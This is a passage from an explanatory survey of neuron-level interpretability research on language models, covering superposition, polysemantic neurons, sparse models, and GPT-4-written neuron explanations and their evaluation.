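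|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant drop in accuracy after suppressing the neurons as support for a causal role. But if the neurons caused hallucinations, one would expect suppressing them to make answers more accurate. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons from the same layers caused a drop more than half as large. The result could still fit the over-compliance account, because a less compliant model might decline some questions it would otherwise have got right, and the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers. Counting false answers and refusals separately would settle whether refusals explain the drop.

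The replication gives clearer evidence against treating these neurons as special. The search selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had left out. As with the sentiment neuron, the L1 penalty had hidden this redundancy. Repeating the search on resampled data often selected different neurons, and at most a quarter of the same neurons ranked at the top under a squared penalty. The searches on trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron was selected for all three sets.

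## Neurons with several unrelated meanings, and why they arise

In the hallucination studies, many neurons carried the same information. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Olah and colleagues (2020) described clear cases of polysemantic neurons in *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another detected only cars, but the next layer spread that information over neurons that mainly detected dogs.

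Polysemantic neurons make it hard to interpret a model part by part. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a high activation could mean either, and a strong weight from it to a neuron in the next layer could be there because of either. Geva and colleagues reported several patterns per neuron in language models, which suggests that these models have polysemantic neurons too.

### One neuron on three kinds of text

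A neuron can seem to have a single meaning just because all the passages examined come from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences in each that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as the Battle of Britain. Those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

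Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern usually changed from one collection of sentences to another, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top tens for random directions, which mix all the coordinates.

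Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by where BERT places sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences from the novels have little in common with the furthest ones from Quora. Annotators probably also imagined some of the patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

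Some neurons did have a more general meaning. The team checked whether the frequency of common words steadily rose or fell as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections.

These results are a strong reason not to trust top passages from a single dataset, but they are weaker evidence about MLP neurons. As in Antverg and Belinkov's study, the "neurons" were coordinates of a BERT layer's output, in this case at a marker at the start of each sentence. These coordinates were no more meaningful than random directions.

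### Storing three features in two numbers

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. Their networks received a list of feature values $x$, compressed it into a shorter list $h$ and tried to rebuild the original:

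$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature. For three features and two numbers, the best arrangement is to put the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_A = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. With $b$ at 0, the network rebuilds the features like this:

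| Features present at strength 1 | A, B and C before ReLU | A, B and C after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes back exactly, because ReLU removes the negative traces it leaves on the other two. Two equally strong features come back at half strength, and three cancel out. A strong feature can also erase a weak one. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.4, A comes back as 0.8 and B as 0.

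The arrangement is worth its errors only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose that each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and measure the error by adding up the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values. The network could instead keep A and B perfectly and always guess the average, $p$, for C. That gives an expected error of $p(1-p)$. With the triangle, the error is ½ when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is

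$$3p^2(1-p) \times \tfrac{1}{2} + p^3 \times 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

| How often each feature is present | Error when the network gives up C | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The triangle works better than leaving out C whenever $p$ is below one third. Leaving out C causes an error every time C appears, while the triangle causes errors only when at least two features appear together, which becomes rare much faster as $p$ falls.

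The trained networks behaved as expected. A network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two numbers kept only the two most important when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so features in a large layer can interfere with each other much less than A and B do.

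The two numbers in the triangle are not strictly neurons, since no nonlinearity acts on $h$ and one could rotate it freely. So Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, including some that computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 10% a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the same network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

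Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their highest activations would show only the main feature, and the others would appear at lower activations, as researchers also see in language models. The theory also fits InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. Those layers detect things like floppy ears, which are rarer in photographs than the simple edges that early layers detect.

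These experiments show that superposition can arise, but not how much of it a language model uses. The researchers made the features sparse and mostly independent. Sparsity is also only one influence on superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition in a similar toy model. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026) that a principled account of why superposition arises has been lacking, and they propose one.

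### Compound words and French text in Pythia

Properties that are numerous and individually rare are a good place to look for superposition in a real model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked at compound words. The model receives "social security" as two tokens, but together they mean something that neither means alone. A model needs to recognise thousands of such pairs, and its early layers don't have a neuron for each.

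To find the neurons involved, the team used $k$-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use at most $k$ neurons. There are many combinations to search, since a layer of 2,048 neurons already contains about 2.1 million pairs. They therefore first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best choice among those. This partly answers Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of the quality of its ranking. They trained probes for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

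For each of 21 compound words, many single neurons almost perfectly separated the compound from word pairs that shared only one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many other phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active on "prime factors" and also on "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated this neuron most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those passages would have labelled it a German detector.

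Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but otherwise responded to different phrases. None identified the phrase reliably by itself, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose each neuron outputs 2 for "social security" and up to 3 for its other phrases. If no other phrase activates more than one of the three, the sum is 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else.

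Compound words also suit superposition because only one pair of words can end at any given token. Two of these features are therefore never present together, and the triangle makes no errors when only one feature is present. The team called this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. The result is good evidence that the information is present in this form, though a probe cannot show whether later layers read it that way. The team also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. An idealised network that packs many phrases into a few dimensions needs both, but other mechanisms could also produce them.

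Some neurons seemed to respond to a single property. The team reasoned that a model might reserve whole neurons for properties of a long stretch of text, such as its language, because these matter at nearly every token. They found one neuron that was active on French and hardly at all on other languages, and another that responded to "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other languages. Removing the corresponding neuron in the largest model, which has about 524,000, raised the error by only 0.2%.

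Gurnee and colleagues avoid claiming that the French neuron is monosemantic. It also responds to French names in English text, which may or may not count as the same feature, and it could respond to something too rare to appear in a random sample of text.

A test can easily miss some of a neuron's meanings. One neuron, used as a classifier of scientific paper titles, scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed titles and false alarms. Yet titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The test's negative examples included so few headings that responding to them hardly lowered the score. The neuron was broader than its label, although its two meanings were related.

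A probe that needs several neurons isn't proof of superposition either. A model could represent a living female footballer with three neurons, one for people who are alive, one for women and one for football. A probe for living female footballers would then need all three neurons, even though each has a clear meaning.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers have observed polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. But a neuron can respond to several things even when the layer has plenty of neurons to represent each one separately.

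The features may not line up with individual neurons, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Suppose that two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, output $a + b$ and $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. Each neuron responds to both features, but half the sum of the outputs gives exactly $a$ and half the difference gives exactly $b$, even when both features are present. The nonlinearity somewhat favors separating the features into different neurons during training, but only weakly if they seldom occur together. Random variation in training may then have more influence on whether they are separated.

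A calculation can also require a mixture. A layer of ReLU neurons cannot multiply two inputs directly, but it can approximate squares with a few straight segments and use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

A network can multiply $x$ and $y$ by computing $((x + y)^2 − (x − y)^2)/4$. With inputs 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4, or 6. The neurons that compute the first square respond whenever $x$ or $y$ is large. A researcher who changed one input at a time would call them polysemantic, although they respond to a single quantity, $x + y$, which the network uses to compute the product.

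The concept may also be one that the researcher doesn't know. For example, a direction might track the entropy of a physical system. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see it rise when a gas gets warmer and when two different gases mix, and might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

It is also possible that features are not directions. A network could use the size of an activation to distinguish meanings. There is some evidence for this in InceptionV1, where scaling up the activations of one layer changed what later layers recognised. In principle, a network could also memorise data in a dense code in which no direction has a meaning. The known constructions of this kind often need more numerical precision than real networks have, so training is unlikely to produce them.

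Superposition is still the better explanation for the most striking cases, because it is hard to think of a calculation that needs "prime factors" and the start of a German word in the same neuron. But the alternatives probably account for some neurons, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A change of coordinates can recover all of a layer's features exactly if there are fewer features than neurons. If there are more, researchers need a method that finds more directions than there are neurons, as sparse autoencoders try to do.

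### Training models to have readable neurons

Another option is to train models so that their neurons are easier to read. In the toy networks, Elhage and colleagues removed superposition by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, but the networks then made larger errors. The researchers expected real models to perform worse without superposition too, because it lets a model behave like a larger one.

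In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), several of the same researchers changed the nonlinearity instead. Each neuron's input is multiplied by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

This favours features that use a single neuron. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same magnitude, shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In blind tests, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The models also predicted text about as well as ordinary ones.

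However, they did so only after the researchers added a normalisation step after the new nonlinearity. This step can make small activations large again by rescaling them. The researchers suspected that the models used it to pass on features spread thinly over many neurons. Such features would be harder to notice than in an ordinary model, because the activations that carry them look negligible. The new nonlinearity made more neurons readable, but it may have made the rest of the model harder to read.

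In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers restricted the weights rather than the activations. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many neurons uses up more of the limited nonzero weights.

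To test whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did it well. An algorithm chose which units (such as neurons and individual reads from the residual stream) to keep, and fixed the others at their average activation. They measured a circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights connecting its units. On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

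The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP help produce two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where it makes the matching mark more likely. These units have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Some units kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

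With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Using larger models improves both, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. The team also trained sparse models to imitate dense ones layer by layer, hoping to explain existing models, but those results are preliminary.

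### Small circuits that the model may not use

A small circuit that can do a task is not necessarily the one the full model uses. In February 2026, a replication of the method on simple English stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits again looked interpretable. The replication also found several signs that some of these circuits misrepresent the model.

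One test used a nonsense version of a task in which the model continues a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 units that got more than 95% of cases right. The real task needed about 10 units for similar performance, so real tasks are easier for the algorithm. But if it can assemble a working circuit for a rule the model never learned, good performance is weak evidence that the circuit existed before pruning.

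Some units also changed their role after pruning. One unit distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model did not. An attention head attended specifically to the person's name in the full model but gave equal weight to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because it had kept only signals that were strong at names and weak elsewhere.

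The clearest failure came from sentences about two people, where the final pronoun had to match the first person. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun that did not fit the second person. This shortcut gave the wrong answer when both people had the same gender. The full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in these same-gender sentences. Many of the circuits from 100 pruning runs gave it a probability near zero, so they must have computed the answer differently from the model.

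The final normalisation explains part of the problem. Pruning removes much of what the model writes to the residual stream, so the normalisation enlarges whatever is left. A unit that pushes the output only slightly towards the right answer in the full model can then determine the answer alone. Keeping the normalisation at its original scale led to much larger circuits, but not all of them generalised better.

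The replication's results show that a search for the smallest circuit can reward a misleading one. They do not show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, and they are little evidence against sparse training itself, because the replication set removed units to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. Setting them to zero usually gave smaller circuits, which is why the replication did it, but averages might have given more faithful ones.

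### Describing single weights

It is also possible to study sparse models without choosing a task or extracting a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, examines when each weight matters. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which wrote 100 short Python functions per weight to predict where the weight matters, for instance at the words "import" and "from". They kept the best function for each weight.

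To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function predicted it mattered. For example, the model's prediction error might be 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If keeping the weight only at the predicted places brings the error down to 2.002, the function has recovered 80% of the effect. They then kept the weight only at the other places. If that gives an error of 2.009, those places account for 10% of the effect. A function passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text. Without the last condition, a function that always returned "yes" would pass.

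In sparse models, 12 to 31% of the weights have a short description that works, though the share depends heavily on how strict the test is. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed one test on new text, and the percentage that passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | One test (%) | Ten samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 35.3 | 15.0 |
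| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The contrast between sparse and dense models is more convincing than any single percentage. It grew when the test became stricter and held for all four language models used to write descriptions, although the percentages varied by up to 30 points. Most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description, though some may only need a richer kind. The best function for one weight in the string-closing circuit failed completely when it could use only the current token, but passed easily when it could also use the previous eight tokens.

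These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does there. They still reveal structure that a neuron's activation hides. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", and a label for the whole neuron would mention only those verbs. Some of its input weights do matter at such verbs and raise its activation, but others matter at "thought" and "believed" and lower it, and several matter at commas and full stops.

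## GPT-4 writes explanations for every neuron of GPT-2 XL

Three years before a language model wrote the Python functions that describe single weights, OpenAI used one to describe neurons. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Someone who spent five minutes on each neuron would need almost 13 years of full-time work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron, then used GPT-4 again to measure how good each explanation was.

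### From activations to a sentence and back

Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list with one token per line, each followed by the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, and asked it to summarise in one sentence what the neuron responded to. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives an example explanation: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

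According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the method (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team used the strongest activations because they led to better explanations than random text did. However, this gives GPT-4 little information about what the neuron does at lower activations.

To test an explanation, the team gave it to GPT-4 with other excerpts, this time without the activations, and had it predict the activation at each token. They call this simulating the neuron. GPT-4 assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the code averages these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4 gives 8 a probability of 50%, and 10 and 0 a probability of 25% each, the predicted activation is 6.5. One request can cover a whole excerpt if the prompt lists its tokens with the word "unknown" in place of each activation and the code reads GPT-4's probabilities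 at each of those places.

The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $s_i$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship between them. Suppose that the explanation is "words for films", and that a neuron has these activations on "the famous film about Batman":

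| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus its average (3) | Predicted minus its average (2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| famous | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| about | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| Batman | 5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The products add up to 50. The squared differences in the two columns add up to 80 and 48, so the score is 50 divided by the square root of 80 × 48, or about 0.81. The explanation scores this high even though it misses one of the two tokens that activate the neuron. If it had also mentioned film characters and GPT-4 had predicted 5 for "Batman", the score would have been 0.97.

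Correlation ignores scale, so predictions half as large would also have scored 0.81. The score is also higher than the share of the variation that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling, which is the square of the correlation. That share is about 65% here, and about 2% for a neuron with a score of 0.15.

### Scoring on top and on random text

The score depends heavily on which excerpts GPT-4 has to predict activations for. Random excerpts measure how well an explanation describes a neuron in general, but most neurons are rarely active. A neuron that is active at one token in a thousand has about a 73% chance of being inactive at all 320 tokens in five random excerpts. Its real activations then don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

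Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed from five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones. The top excerpts guarantee that the sample includes text that activates the neuron, and the random ones lower the score of an explanation so broad that it fits almost any text. But half of the excerpts still have very high activations, like those GPT-4 used to write the explanation. If a neuron responds strongly to film titles and weakly to legal terms, an explanation that mentions only films could score well.

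Atkinson and Feucht's reason for accepting this is that a neuron with several unrelated meanings may have no short explanation, but researchers can still check whether the method would work once someone had separated the meanings. A high top-and-random score thus supports a claim only about the neuron's strongest activations. High scores on random text are better evidence of a single meaning. OpenAI published a list of neurons with such scores, and the project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describe them as "possibly monosemantic?"

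### Low scores, especially in larger models

OpenAI's post announcing the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores also fell with depth. The average top-and-random score was already only 0.147 in layer 10, which is in the first quarter of the network.

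The team found some of the more interesting neurons, including neurons for similes, by comparing explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token. If a neuron responds to "film" wherever the word appears, the table predicts its activations well without any explanation. If an explanation predicts them much better than the table does, the neuron must depend on context.

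A low score does not prove that a neuron has no clear meaning, because GPT-4 could have written a poor explanation or predicted activations badly from a good one. Paid contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and human judgements showed that GPT-4 was worse than people at predicting activations from an explanation. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from GPT-4.

GPT-4's explanations scored higher after it revised them, though OpenAI's post does not give the size of the gain. The team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, recorded the neuron's activations on them and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation based on the results. For example, a sentence about 1850 would test the explanation "years", and if the neuron stayed inactive, GPT-4 could narrow the explanation to recent years. Revision shows GPT-4 text that looks relevant but doesn't activate the neuron, which the top excerpts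 lack.

The average score also rose as explainers became more capable, but only slowly. The score fell steeply as the model under study got larger. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and larger models have more of them. This is a serious problem for the project's long-term aim of using explanations to look for safety problems in OpenAI's largest models. If explainers improve slowly while the models under study grow, scores could get worse. Training models with a different nonlinearity did raise the scores, as one would expect from the work on softmax linear units, but that does not help with existing models.

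In August 2023, OpenAI disclosed a bug in the data. The team had run the GPT-2 models with a faster version of their nonlinearity that gives slightly different results. In GPT-2 small, the activations were wrong by a median of 0.009, and only one in a thousand was wrong by more than about 0.17. Errors of this size would hardly affect a high correlation that depends on a few strong activations, but they could matter more for neurons whose activations are always small.

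### Replacing a neuron with its explanation

A correlation treats all mistakes of the same size alike, including those at tokens where the neuron makes no difference to the output. Bills and colleagues developed a second score that takes the output into account. While GPT-2 processed a text, they replaced the neuron's activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted from the explanation, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's overall average $\mu$, as in mean ablation. The ablation score is

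$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\ m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu),\ m(x)\big)\right]}$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $n$ is the neuron's activation, $s(x)$ is the prediction, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the tokens of a text. It compares each of two probability distributions with their midpoint, using the KL divergence, and takes the average of the two results. Unlike the KL divergence, it does not depend on the order of the distributions. For the example in the first section, a split of 0.8 and 0.2 against an even split, it is about 0.05.

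Perfect predictions leave the output unchanged and score 1. Predictions score 0 if they change the output as much as the constant average does, and below 0 if they change it more. If the average changes the output by 0.010 and the predictions change it by 0.004, the score is 0.6.

This is a better test of whether an explanation covers the activations that matter, but it requires running the model again for every neuron and excerpt. The team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

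GPT-4 might also have written explanations that only GPT-4 could use, such as strange wording that happens to lead to good predictions. To check, the team asked people which explanations they preferred. People tended to choose the ones that scored higher, so explanations that make sense to people do seem to score better.

### Directions that are easier to explain than neurons

Bills and colleagues then used the score to look for a direction that was easier to explain, rather than for a better explanation of a given neuron. A direction's activation is a weighted sum of the activations of a layer's neurons.

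The search starts from a random direction. GPT-4 explains it and predicts its activations in the usual way. The researchers hold these predictions fixed and adjust the direction's weights slightly so that its real activations correlate better with the predictions. GPT-4 then explains the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

In layer 10, the directions that the search found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Only about 1.5% of neurons scored above 0.718. The same explainer did much better with these directions than with neurons in the same layer, which is evidence that the neurons' low scores are partly due to the choice of neurons as units.

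However, the comparison is uneven because the search selected directions for their score, while every neuron in the layer was included. There are also infinitely many directions, so it is not very surprising that some match a short sentence well. The result does not show that the model uses these directions, or that a manageable number of them would account for everything the layer does. Learned dictionaries, which researchers later scored in much the same way, are at least trained to reconstruct all of a layer's activations.

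### Limitations in OpenAI's own account

In its post, OpenAI acknowledges that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex to describe in a short sentence, either because the neuron has many meanings or because it represents something people have no word for. Several team members also noticed problems while examining explanations by hand, and Leo Gao was the first to notice that the explanations were often too broad.

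The method also describes only the text that activates a neuron, not how the neuron comes to be active or what effect it has. A neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might help the model count sentences, and "full stops" would be an equally good explanation in both cases. A high-scoring explanation describes a correlation in ordinary text, so it could fail badly on unusual text.

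Finally, the procedure takes a lot of computation. EleutherAI, a research group that later built a cheaper version, estimated the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000 for 1.5 million units in GPT-2, or about 13 cents per unit.

### Testing the best explanations on new sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the high-scoring explanations were right. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all strings that fit the explanation and on no others.

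Huang and colleagues built two sets of sentences for each neuron to test for two kinds of error in its explanation. To find strings that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To find strings that activate the neuron but don't fit the explanation, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

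On average, only 64% of the strings that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (recall). The table lists some of the errors.

| Explanation (shortened) | Activates the neuron | Fits but doesn't activate it | Also activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about the Declaration of Independence |
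| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
| "Most" and words of comparison | "most people" | "the most talented artist" | A sentence about palpable hostility |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence about a doorknob |

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, which makes the recall figure hard to compare with the original score. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on "Wednesday" and 0.1 on "Independence", the second counts as an error in the explanation, although Bills and colleagues only claimed to explain the strongest activations. The same rule makes the precision figure more damaging. Even the weakest positive activation would have counted as a success, but more than a third of the strings that fitted the explanation produced no positive activation.

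The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high. It averaged 0.56 for the 300 explanations, and 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contain information about their neurons. The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the scores from GPT-4, so among these neurons a higher GPT-4 score did not mean a more accurate explanation. The GPT-4 score may still be useful in general, because all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and differences within such a narrow range may be mostly noise.

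The team also tried combining several neurons from a layer whose explanations had similar meanings. They trained a linear probe on these neurons to predict whether a string fitted the explanation, and did the same with randomly chosen neurons. The F1 scores were:

| Neurons in the probe | Chosen by explanation | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

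The explanation is a good guide for choosing one neuron but hardly matters for choosing 16. Huang and colleagues infer that the search had already found most of the relevant neurons. But the strong result for random neurons also suggests that the information is spread widely over the layer, much as Dalvi and colleagues found for parts of speech in LSTMs.

### Why a high score can hide many errors

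The ten excerpts behind a top-and-random score rarely contain the cases on which an explanation fails. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. But the top excerpts all contain "2000", so the error affects the score only if "2001" happens to appear in a random excerpt. If a fraction $q$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of five does is

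$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this chance is about 0.5%, and the explanation can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' test would reveal the error, because about half of the sentences written to fit the explanation would contain "2001".

An explanation can also score high despite missing activations that the excerpts contain, because a correlation depends mostly on the largest values. Ten excerpts have 640 tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on five of these tokens and 1 on 20 others, and the explanation correctly predicts the five strong activations but none of the weak ones. The explanation scores 0.98, although its recall is only 20%, since it covers five of the 25 tokens on which the neuron is active.

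Together, those 20 weak activations add less to the residual stream than the five strong ones do. But they can still matter to someone who wants to know whether a neuron is involved in a particular behaviour, because the neuron may be involved even if its explanation doesn't mention that behaviour.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations describe the neurons' role in the model's predictions. They used interchange interventions, which copy activations from one prompt to another. For example, GPT-2 XL processes "The year after 2023 is" with a neuron's activation replaced by its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year that the model uses to answer, the model should continue with "2001".

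They chose four common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that covered about 80,000 of the explanations, and wrote tasks that depend on them, such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing the right tense and naming a country's capital. They then swapped the activations of many neurons at once, from 1% to 100% of a layer. They selected the neurons by how well, according to GPT-4, the concept explained them, by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts, or at random.

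Neurons selected using GPT-4's explanations were about as effective as random ones on most tasks. For numbers, they did better than random neurons but much worse than the neurons whose activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the 1,280 neurons (20%) that followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. In the middle and later layers, even swapping a whole layer had no effect unless the team swapped several consecutive layers together. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

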